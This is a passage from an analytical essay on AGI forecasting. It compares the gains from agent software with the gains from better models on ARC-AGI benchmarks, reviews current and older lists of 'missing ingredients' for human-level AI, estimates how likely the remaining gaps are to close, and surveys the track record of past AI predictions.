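The largest reported gain came from a complete agent system. NVIDIA (2026) put Claude Opus 5 inside software called AVO, which adds persistent memory, tools and a supervisor that can step in when progress stalls, somewhat as Soar sets itself a new goal at an impasse. The system scored 100% on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, while ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.16% on the standard test. The two figures come from different games, and developers can practise on the public ones, so the software may have contributed less than the 70-point difference. NVIDIA had built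 AVO to speed up programs for graphics chips. It adapted the software by changing the interface to the task, but chose not to add a part that builds explicit models of the games.

Hybrids with a specialised symbolic part have done best where training data are scarce. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus reports an experiment by Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University in which robots had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack piece by piece. With three blocks, a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural system. With four blocks, which the hybrid had not seen before, it succeeded 78% of the time, while the neural systems always failed. The hybrid also used almost a hundred times less energy. Marcus acknowledges that people had built it for this purpose.

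Scientific American reports another case from the AI researcher Jiayuan Mao. A network needed 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. When a network only recognised the objects and a symbolic program did the reasoning, the combined system reached the same accuracy with 70,000 examples, and 92% with 7,000.

This is all consistent with Sutton's argument, because he said that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. The test is whether the advantage lasts as networks improve. It has shrunk a great deal in planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro matched conventional planners overall without using tools, but it remains large in chess.

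### Better networks in similar software

The opposite experiment keeps the software much the same and replaces the network. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. If ARC Prize's standard set-up stayed the same, better networks raised the score from under 1% to over 60% in a few months.

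Claude Code went through a similar change, which is hard to explain on Marcus's account of its success. The writer Paul Ford, who had been using it for some time, wrote in the New York Times that it had always been helpful, but in November 2025 "it suddenly got much better" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2026). *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, connects the improvement with Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5, a new model that programmers used inside Claude Code. It quotes Willison's remark that small improvements had carried the models across "an invisible capability line". The arithmetic of ten steps would lead one to expect such a jump, since writing a program takes many steps and one bad mistake can spoil it.

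Claude Code had its loop and if-then rules before November, so they cannot explain the sudden change by themselves. The new model is the more likely cause, although Anthropic may have improved the software at the same time, and the reports of the change are programmers' impressions rather than measurements. The number of branches in the source code is weak evidence either way, because any large program has many.

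But a network can improve without getting larger. Opus 4.5's performance may have come more from its training in programming than from its size, and Anthropic has not published enough to tell. People who say that scaling explains recent progress often count such training as scaling, which goes beyond the strong scaling hypothesis of 2020.

Dividing the credit for a finished system into exact shares would also be a mistake. If a game requires both a capable network and a way to remember earlier levels, a system with only one of them may score close to zero. Whichever part the engineers add last will then seem responsible for nearly the whole result.

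### Tools that the model writes

Whether a code interpreter counts as one of the missing components depends on whether engineers or the model supplies the knowledge in the programs it runs. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra while letting it run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then another for the rules of combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. It wrote other tools for other games.

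People supplied the interpreter that Astra used, a general tool for carrying out instructions exactly, and the model wrote the instructions. Unlike Rolfe and Haugh's functional packages or Cyc's special-purpose reasoners, the interpreter contained nothing about particular subjects such as mazes, guards or planning, so Sutton's rule against building in human discoveries hardly applies to it.

The interpreter does match one kind of item on the lists. Laird and Wray required a symbol system, and Marcus wanted operations that work for any value of a variable. Networks learned approximate versions of both in training, but engineers added the interpreter, which provides exact ones. The result for symbol manipulation is therefore mixed. The lists get less support on planning and models of the world, because in this case the model wrote the components itself.

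A proof checker is more specialised, since people wrote the rules of logic into it. In the mathematical results of late 2026, it could reject a false step but not suggest a true one. It checked the model's work roughly as a referee checks a mathematician's, but more strictly and much faster.

### A symbolic program by itself

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tests AlexNot, a program with no neural network, on the abstract reasoning puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. If learning and scale explained everything, such a program should do very badly. For each puzzle, AlexNot looks for a program that turns the input grids into the output grids. It prefers simple programs that make few errors, on the principle that anyone who understands some data can describe it briefly. An evolutionary search generates and improves the candidates,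 and built-in pattern-matchers, based on ideas such as movement and counting, guide the search.

AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public puzzles (13.33%), about as many as the third-placed team in the 2025 contest solved in the private set. Each puzzle took only 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035. People can read every step of the program's reasoning. A related program rediscovered equations in physics and biology from a few noisy measurements.

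Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that had won the 2025 contest. The combination scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. ARC Prize had recorded 24.03% for NVARC alone, so if the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, AlexNot added 7.5 points, and more than half of the puzzles it could solve would have been beyond NVARC. This suggests that the symbolic program has strengths of its own, although a second neural system might also have raised the score.

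The experiment shows that symbolic methods can be useful for new problems, and its result is impressive for the price. It does not show that they can compete with the best systems. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's test, and the winner of the 2026 contest did slightly better. AlexNot's designers do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. Their program also fits Sutton's account in one respect, because it relies heavily on search.

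### Engineering the exercises

NVARC was less purely a product of learning than it looks. The contest's time limit left no room for long reasoning, so the team did the reasoning beforehand. NVIDIA says the team broke puzzles down into concepts and used language models to generate a large, varied set of new puzzles in stages. These training puzzles already contained the knowledge of what such puzzles involve, so the small networks trained on them only had to recognise patterns and adapt them.

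Developers of large models do the same on a much greater scale. They choose and filter the training text, pay people to compare answers, and build practice environments where a program can check whether the model succeeded. This work can matter more than the model's size. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on human examples and preferences, over those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton was unsure whether language models illustrate the bitter lesson, because they use enormous amounts of computation but also of human knowledge.

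Brooks would say that this work builds in knowledge as much as designing a component does. It is certainly engineering, and "scaling" is a misleading name for it. But the people who set problems for DeepSeek-R1 did not have to know how to program backtracking, just as a teacher who sets exercises in long division does not have to know how a pupil's brain will carry them out. Cyc's staff and the designers of Soar had to specify the method itself. Developers' choice of exercises supports the view that the listed capacities matter, but not the claim that people must design the mechanisms behind them.

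## Which ingredients are said to be missing now?

By 2025 language models had learned much of what the older lists required, so newer lists concentrate on what is left. Nearly all of them include learning that continues after a system's release. Some identify what is missing as a capacity, and others as a component or a way of building the whole system. Few describe a result that would show they were wrong.

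### Ten abilities and a zero

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including Bengio and Marcus, define AGI as AI with at least the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many kinds of test and finding which scores rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10 points.

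| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The memory storage tasks include recalling the name of someone the model met yesterday and formatting a balance sheet as discussed earlier in the week. Neither model scored any points for memory storage. Both also lost all four points for accuracy of recall because they often made things up.

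Hendrycks and colleagues do not accept every way of achieving these capacities. They call very long contexts and external search "capability contortions", which use a strength to hide a weakness. They expect these to fail on work that takes weeks, and suggest instead a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. Yet a model with a searchable log of its conversations could name the person it met yesterday. Whether it should get the points depends on whether the log counts as part of the system.

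Another problem with the choice of theory is that comparing people's scores shows how people differ, not what a mind needs. Nearly all adults know that hidden objects still exist, so this knowledge produces no differences in their scores and would not show up as a separate ability, however essential it is. Hendrycks and colleagues partly cover such knowledge with extra tasks, such as judging whether a video is physically possible.

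### What an average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could mislead. A system could score 90 while remembering nothing from one day to the next. Fourati proposes a stricter way to combine the ten scores, based on the generalised mean:

Mₚ = (average of sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Here the s's are the scores, and p determines how far a high score can make up for a low one. For two abilities scored at 100% and 25%, p = 1 gives the ordinary average, 62.5%. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, 50%, and at p = −1 it is 40%. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (the published total is now 57%) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

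The principle is reasonable, but the exact figures mean little when one score is zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny constant. A constant of one millionth gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, the figure he reports. One thousandth would have given about 31% from the same scores.

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would presumably score higher. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better inside an agent scaffold, especially on memory, but this was an informal guess and depends on counting the scaffold as part of the system.

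### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that testers should evaluate a whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and people will use them together. They admit that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

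Their list has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. By design, the list does not specify how a system achieves any of them.

Burnell and colleagues propose secret tests of each faculty, given under the same conditions to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system's profile would show what percentage of these adults it beats on each faculty. Probably only a minority of people would themselves beat half the sample on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would do so, but they are correlated, so the share would be higher.

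So far the researchers have published profiles only of imaginary systems. They found large gaps in the available tests of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to write new tests. Their main hypothesis, which is testable in principle, is that a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will fail at some real tasks that most people can do. A system that had such a weakness but didn't fail at any of these tasks would be evidence against the list.

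### LeCun's six modules

LeCun's proposal is about components. In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he described six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, a world model predicts how it would change, and an actor proposes actions. A cost module rates the predicted states, a short-term memory keeps track of them, and a configurator prepares the other modules for the task. To plan, the system searches for the actions with the lowest total cost:

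C(s₁) + C(s₂) + C(s₃) + …

The world model predicts each state from the previous state and the action taken there, much as MuZero's does. But MuZero learned its model by playing for rewards, while LeCun wants a system to learn most of its model by watching. He wants the model to predict an abstract description of what comes next, not every pixel. In a video taken from a car, for example, it should predict where the other cars will go and ignore the movement of leaves.

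People would choose these modules and fix the part of the cost that works like pain or hunger in an animal. The system would learn the rest. LeCun can therefore still hold, as he did in 2017, that none of Marcus's ten elements has to be innate, but he now proposes a fixed layout of modules, much like the architecture researchers did. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build systems with world models, lasting memory and the ability to plan.

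The Flip Test of physical prediction gives him mixed support. The video generators did badly, which fits his view that generating pixels is a poor way to learn how the world works. But a language model did much better, and nobody had given it a separate world model.

### Experience and novelty

Sutton thinks language models are built the wrong way. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he said that they imitate what people say and have no goal in the world, so there is no basis for judging from what happens next whether they were right. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives them something like a goal during training, but it doesn't address his complaint that they stop learning at release.

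Sutton's alternative, called OaK, is a cycle that repeats indefinitely. An agent picks out a feature of its experience, sets a goal of reaching it and learns a skill for getting there. It then learns to predict the results of using that skill, and uses the predictions to plan. For example, a robot might notice that doors open, learn to open them and later plan a route through one. Designers would supply the cycle but no knowledge of doors. Sutton has not specified what language models would have to do to prove him wrong.

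Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The three versions of ARC-AGI were attempts to find such tasks. Models have caught up on all three, on the last with the help of software that preserved their reasoning. Chollet's test can never be passed for good, since someone may always think of another task, but a long run of failed attempts to find one would be strong evidence that AGI had arrived. The test concerns a capacity, adapting to the unfamiliar, although his company, Ndea, is also betting on a method, in which neural networks guide a search for programs.

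### What laboratory heads say

Heads of AI companies also disagree about what is missing. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency as missing. The same month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that learning on the job might not be a barrier, because broad training and long contexts could give models most of what people gain from it.

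Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three people from smaller companies what the best technical explanation would be if there were no superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge of Zyphra suggested that models might master whatever people test without generalising to real work, and that continual learning might prove impossibly hard, though he thought this unlikely. John Schulman of Thinking Machines expected weak judgement and poor self-checking to keep holding models back. He said people greet each new model as AGI, then find after a month or so that it seems dumb. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten thought the answer depended on how far transformers with reinforcement learning are from the best possible learner.

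| Proposal | What is missing | Kind of claim | Test that could show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Lasting memory, accurate recall and parts of vision, among others | Capacity | Tasks for each ability, but none for whether AGI needs all ten |
| Burnell and colleagues | Not yet measured | Capacity | A system weak in one faculty does everything most people can |
| LeCun | A world model used for planning | Component | No pass mark |
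| Sutton | Learning from reward throughout life | Method of construction | None specified |
| Chollet | Efficient adaptation to new tasks | Capacity | People can still devise tasks that are easy for them and hard for a supposed AGI |
| Sutskever | Generalisation as good as people's | Capacity | None specified |

### What the new lists kept

Both new lists of abilities include learning and a lasting store of knowledge, the two items on all five of the architecture researchers' lists. Continual learning is an old requirement, Laird and Wray's R11. Speed is also an old requirement, Newell's second criterion. Planning has become a minor item, worth one point out of a hundred on Hendrycks and colleagues' list. Burnell and colleagues count knowledge of one's own thinking as a full faculty, but it is not one of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities.

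Neither list includes symbols, and neither gives causal reasoning or emotion a main heading. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skill because they say they are measuring minds. They give two points for common sense, which was Cyc's whole purpose, and GPT-4 got both.

The main new item is the ability to avoid making things up. Earlier researchers had little reason to list it, because a program like Cyc could reach a false conclusion but could not cite an article that nobody had written. Making things up may not reflect a missing capacity. Training that encourages confident claims may be partly to blame, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. That fits OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy better before it was trained as an assistant.

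### The saxophone student

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel made the clearest forecast that depends on one ingredient, the ability to improve with practice. Writing for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he argued that companies were slow to use language models because the models lack this ability. He had spent over a hundred hours getting them to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and rated them five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. A model could pick up his preferences during a session but lost them when the session ended.

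Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. Summaries of earlier sessions didn't solve the problem. Claude Code would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement because its summary had left out why the change was made.

He gave 50/50 odds that by 2028 an AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for receipts. He gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand his preferences as well as a human editor would. If progress stopped in 2025, he expected AI to replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

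One of the writers of the scenario *AI 2027* replied that he saw a 50% chance that continual learning would be solved by the end of 2028, because AI would speed up research on it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed that a distinct ingredient was missing. He argued that people learn at work by noticing what went well and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. Models were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but he considered these differences of degree. He also estimated that a human lifetime of thinking takes about 3 × 10²³ calculations, while developers would soon use 10²⁷ to train one model, enough for over 3,000 lifetimes. If that is right, an algorithm that learned as efficiently as people do could surpass them without more computing power.

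Patel (2025) took the argument further in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Companies were paying for practice environments that taught AI models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel thought this made no sense if a human-like learner was close, since such a learner could pick up these skills at work.

### A new forecast with the same diagnosis

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics had changed his mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argued that AI research suits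 models even better than mathematics does, because it rewards persistence and combining known ideas, and because experiments quickly show whether a change has worked.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still maintained that models lacked basic abilities for learning on the job, and remarked that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be his video editor. But he had changed his mind about how the gap would close. He now expected automated researchers to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and general ability to follow.

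A critic, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part of AI research is defining what to measure. Patel answered that good measures exist, such as a model's loss on text it has not seen, or how fast it masters a new video game. He has a strong case on loss, which researchers used to guide a decade of progress. His case is weaker on the ability he found missing in 2025, because his own example takes six months of editing to test. An automated researcher can't try thousands of ideas that way without finding a faster test.

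He also described a study of models' initial training, which found that better data explained more of the progress from 2019 to 2026 than better network designs did. If the same is true of learning on the job, the solution may be new training exercises rather than a new component.

### Longer estimates

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful about the feedback loop. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10–20% chance that, within three years, AI researchers would set off a burst of about ten years' worth of progress in six months. He doubts that they could get that much more out of a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, put the chance of such a burst above 50% and expected weaknesses such as inefficient learning to disappear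 quickly once research was automated. Neither treats a missing ingredient as the main obstacle.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) made a forecast about the whole list in *A Definition of AGI*, which Adam Khoja had helped write. They expected most of what remained to come from ordinary research and engineering. Khoja gave a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. According to a later note on the essay, newer models had made him more confident. Such a score requires at least 5 of the 10 points for memory storage. Henning, in *Continual Learning*, argues that nobody can forecast this, because a score stuck at zero gives no trend to extend. The warning about extrapolation is fair, but a zero can also come from a scoring rule that ignores partial progress.

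Most members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) doubted in early 2025 that neural networks alone would be enough. In the AAAI's survey of 475 people, mostly academics, 76% also thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question about scaling didn't specify what was missing. It also left unclear which later advances would count as scaling, so it will be hard to say who was right even after AGI arrives.

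### Marcus's wagers

In 2022 Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of five things by then: follow a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk did not take the bet.

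Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, agreed to a different bet with Marcus at the end of 2024. It keeps four of those tasks, drops the cooking and adds six more, including learning almost any new video game within hours and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. If AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. Three of the tasks require work worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, so Brundage can't win unless AI does at least one of them.

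The wager has a year left. Models had learned the simple games of ARC-AGI-3 by December 2026, and Erdil expects AI to beat any game on Steam, a large online shop, by the end of 2027. The terms name only capacities, so either a neural network without any symbolic component or the kind of hybrid that Marcus recommends could win the bet for Brundage.

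## How much should the record of the old lists change a forecast?

People who name a missing ingredient today make the same kind of claim found in the older lists, so how the older items fared is evidence about the new ones. Two of the lists are suitable for a tally. Laird and Wray proposed twelve requirements as necessary for human-level intelligence, and Marcus named ten elements in a debate about whether people had to build them in. These 22 entries reduce to nine after merging those that overlap and leaving out those that can't be scored from the evidence.

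| Item | Laird and Wray | Marcus | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols and variables | R1 | Structured representations; operations over variables | Arose in general training, in approximate form |
| Objects and places, including those out of sight | R6 | Objects; sets, locations and paths; spatiotemporal contiguity | Arose in general training |
| Large and diverse knowledge | R3 | – | Arose in general training |
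| Causality | – | Causality | Arose in general training for ordinary causes |
| Visual knowledge | R2 | Translational invariance | Arose with targeted training on labelled pictures |
| Deliberation | R9 | – | Arose with targeted training |
| Knowledge of one's own knowledge and thinking | R8 | – | Still weak, apart from a rough sense of what one knows |
| Diverse and comprehensive learning | R10 | – | Still weak at learning broadly from little data |
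| Incremental learning during operation | R11 | – | Still weak; stored notes supply part of it |

Four of the seven missing entries are too vague or untestable. R0 requires one fixed structure for all tasks, which any single network has. R4 and R5 require knowledge of differing generality and at diverse levels, but don't specify how much variety. R7 requires hierarchical knowledge about control, and no one can tell from behaviour alone whether such knowledge is hierarchical. Marcus's other three elements (the type-token distinction, affordances and cost-benefit analysis) are clear enough, but the tests discussed so far do not isolate them.

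### A naive estimate

Networks acquired six of the nine items through training. The rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns a count like this into a probability for the next case:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of cases and k the number of successes. The rule assumes that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any evidence. With six successes in nine cases, it gives 7/11, or 0.64. On this estimate, the next capacity that somebody calls missing has a 64% chance of appearing through training.

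The estimate of 0.64 depends on some debatable scoring. Counting the original entries separately gives 12 successes out of 15 and raises the estimate to 0.76. Giving models credit for self-knowledge and broad learning, because they have part of each, raises it to 0.82. Marking causality as weak, because models still struggle with open-ended counterfactuals, lowers it to 0.55.

The estimate also doesn't specify a time period. Laird and Wray's list is sixteen years old and Marcus's is nine. If an item has the same chance of falling every year, a 64% chance over sixteen years implies a 27% chance over the next five, and a 64% chance over nine years implies a 43% chance over the next five.

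### What the count leaves out

The rule wrongly treats the items as separate experiments. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that training supplies 80% of listed capacities or only 30%. Six successes in nine independent cases would favour the 80% figure by about 8 to 1, making this person 89% confident in it. But most of the six successes came from two developments, large-scale training on broad data and reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. If the record amounts to two successes and one failure, it favours the 80% figure by only 2 to 1, and the person should be 67% confident.

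The items that remain are also likely to be harder than those that fell. If half of all items were easy, with a 90% chance of falling in a decade, and half were hard, with a 20% chance, 55% would fall in the first decade. Eight out of nine of the remaining items would be hard, so only 28% of the remainder would fall in the second decade. Somebody who extrapolated from the first decade would expect 55%, about twice as many.

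Critics also replace items on their lists once systems master them, and sometimes earlier. *ARC Prize 2025* previewed the games of ARC-AGI-3 when the best system had solved only about half of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Designers have good reason to do this, since a new test can measure something the old one missed. But they choose tasks that current systems fail, so there will be a list of failures for as long as anyone can find such tasks. The existence of a list is therefore weak evidence of a lasting obstacle.

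Finally, engineers can work around a capacity that a network lacks. Incremental learning counts as a failure in the table, yet GPT-6 Astra learned new games almost perfectly once software preserved its earlier reasoning. When predicting what AI will be able to do, forecasters should treat a successful workaround as removing the obstacle, even though the network still lacks the capacity. The lists may also have omitted a necessary capacity, such as the ability to avoid making things up.

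### Four obstacles or one

Many forecasts depend on several ingredients at once. Suppose that human-level AI requires four more, and that each has a 0.7 chance of arriving in the next five years. If they arrive independently, the chance of getting all four is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. If one advance would bring all of them, the chance is 0.7.

| Missing ingredients | Chance of having all, if independent | Chance of having all, if they arrive together |
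|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.70 |

Two people who agree about every ingredient could still differ by almost five years if one assumes the ingredients arrive together and the other assumes they are independent. If the yearly chance for each ingredient stays constant, the probability of having all four reaches 50% after 2.9 years in the first case and 7.6 years in the second. Counting from December 2026, that means late 2029 or mid-2034.

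In 2018 Marcus thought that different kinds of task would probably have their own innate requirements, such as tree search for board games, operations on syntactic trees for language, and theory of mind for forming coalitions. That would make the ingredients fairly independent. But general training produced both grammar and simple reasoning about false beliefs, so at least some ingredients arrived together. People who expect AI to automate AI research have another reason to expect joint arrival, because faster research would help with every remaining problem. Someone who finds independence and joint arrival equally plausible should average the two estimates, which gives 0.47.

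A forecaster can also easily count one obstacle several times. "Continual learning", "storing long-term memories" and "learning on the job" are largely the same problem. If the chance of solving it is 0.7, treating it as three independent problems would cut that to 0.34 without any new evidence.

### How long the claims lasted

Some claims failed quickly. In 2012 the designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge thought it wildly implausible that statistics about words could solve its test sentences, but a language model scored 90% seven years later. In 2017 recurrent networks that had learned "jump" could not carry out "jump twice". Six years later a suitably trained network matched people on a similar test. In 2023 language models failed at Blocksworld planning problems when the names were disguised, but within about three years one nearly matched the best conventional planner on disguised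 problems.

These intervals of seven, six and three years overstate how much faster obstacles are falling, because a claim made in 2023 could not have taken more than three years to fall by 2026. They also leave out claims that are still standing. McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic interference in 1989, and after 37 years nobody has found a general cure. The short intervals are better evidence about tests than about ingredients, since a system can pass a test while part of the problem behind it remains.

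### Early predictions of human-level AI

Some of the optimists' forecasts were badly wrong. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of symbolic AI, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be technically capable of any human work within twenty years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, then in 1970 moved the date of an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation.

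Muehlhauser (2016), who read many of these predictions in their original context, thinks people often exaggerate the hype of the time. Simon, for example, expected people to keep an economic advantage over machines in work that required flexible handling of rough surroundings. The most extreme quotation, in which Minsky promises a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, comes from a 1970 magazine article. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

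A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence, and 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said later. By 2022, the first two groups had turned out to be wrong. Muehlhauser found few predictions of human-level AI in the decades after 1973, and thinks the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems.

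Early optimism came partly from a belief that chess and general intelligence rest on the same principles, so that a program that mastered chess would be close to general intelligence. This turned out to be wrong, as the program that beat Kasparov could only play chess.

Some early claims about missing ingredients held up much better. Muehlhauser judges that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was largely right in 1965 about the limits of the AI methods then in use, and for roughly the right reasons. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that pattern recognition and translation might require a different kind of computer, in which no single component would have a simple, describable function. Modern neural networks fit that description fairly well, although they run on conventional digital chips. The gap Shannon identified was real, but filling it took about half a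 century.

### A habit of saying twenty years

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Predicting AI in about twenty years makes a forecaster's work seem relevant, with little risk of being proved wrong during the forecaster's career. The data gave less support to the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

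Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so the inventor Ray Kurzweil was counted as both an expert and a non-expert. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers.

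The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in an edited version came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The collection is therefore better evidence about those groups than about experts in general.

Armstrong and Sotala's explanation of why such forecasts are difficult applies more widely. People judge well when they get quick feedback, but forecasters of human-level AI get none for decades. People are also better at predicting "grind", meaning a known amount of hard work, than "insight". Armstrong and Sotala gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs insight, and saw no good way to estimate when it would be solved.

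### Milestones in the expert surveys

Forecasts of narrower achievements are easier to check. Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has run three surveys asking researchers who publish at leading AI conferences about such milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first, which had 352 respondents in 2016. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares forecasts from that survey and the 2022 one with events up to 2023. The dates below are those by which respondents as a group gave a milestone a 50% chance of being reached.

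| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2025 | 2023 |
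| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

Alexander found the 2016 forecasts well balanced, with six milestones arriving earlier than expected and six later. That finding depends on how one summarises the answers. Alexander's summary put the history essay in 2023, which was exactly right, while Grace and colleagues' published aggregate put it in 2026.

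The 2022 forecasts did much worse. All nine milestones that Alexander counted as achieved came earlier than predicted, and some, such as poker, came before the survey itself. ChatGPT met five others about three months after the survey, when respondents had expected them to take four to ten years. Alexander suggests that people express how hard a task feels as a number of years, whatever the current date. If forecasters always gave the same number of years, the typical forecast date would have moved later by the full time between the two surveys, and if they always gave the same date, it would not have moved. It moved three years later, which is half the time between the surveys.

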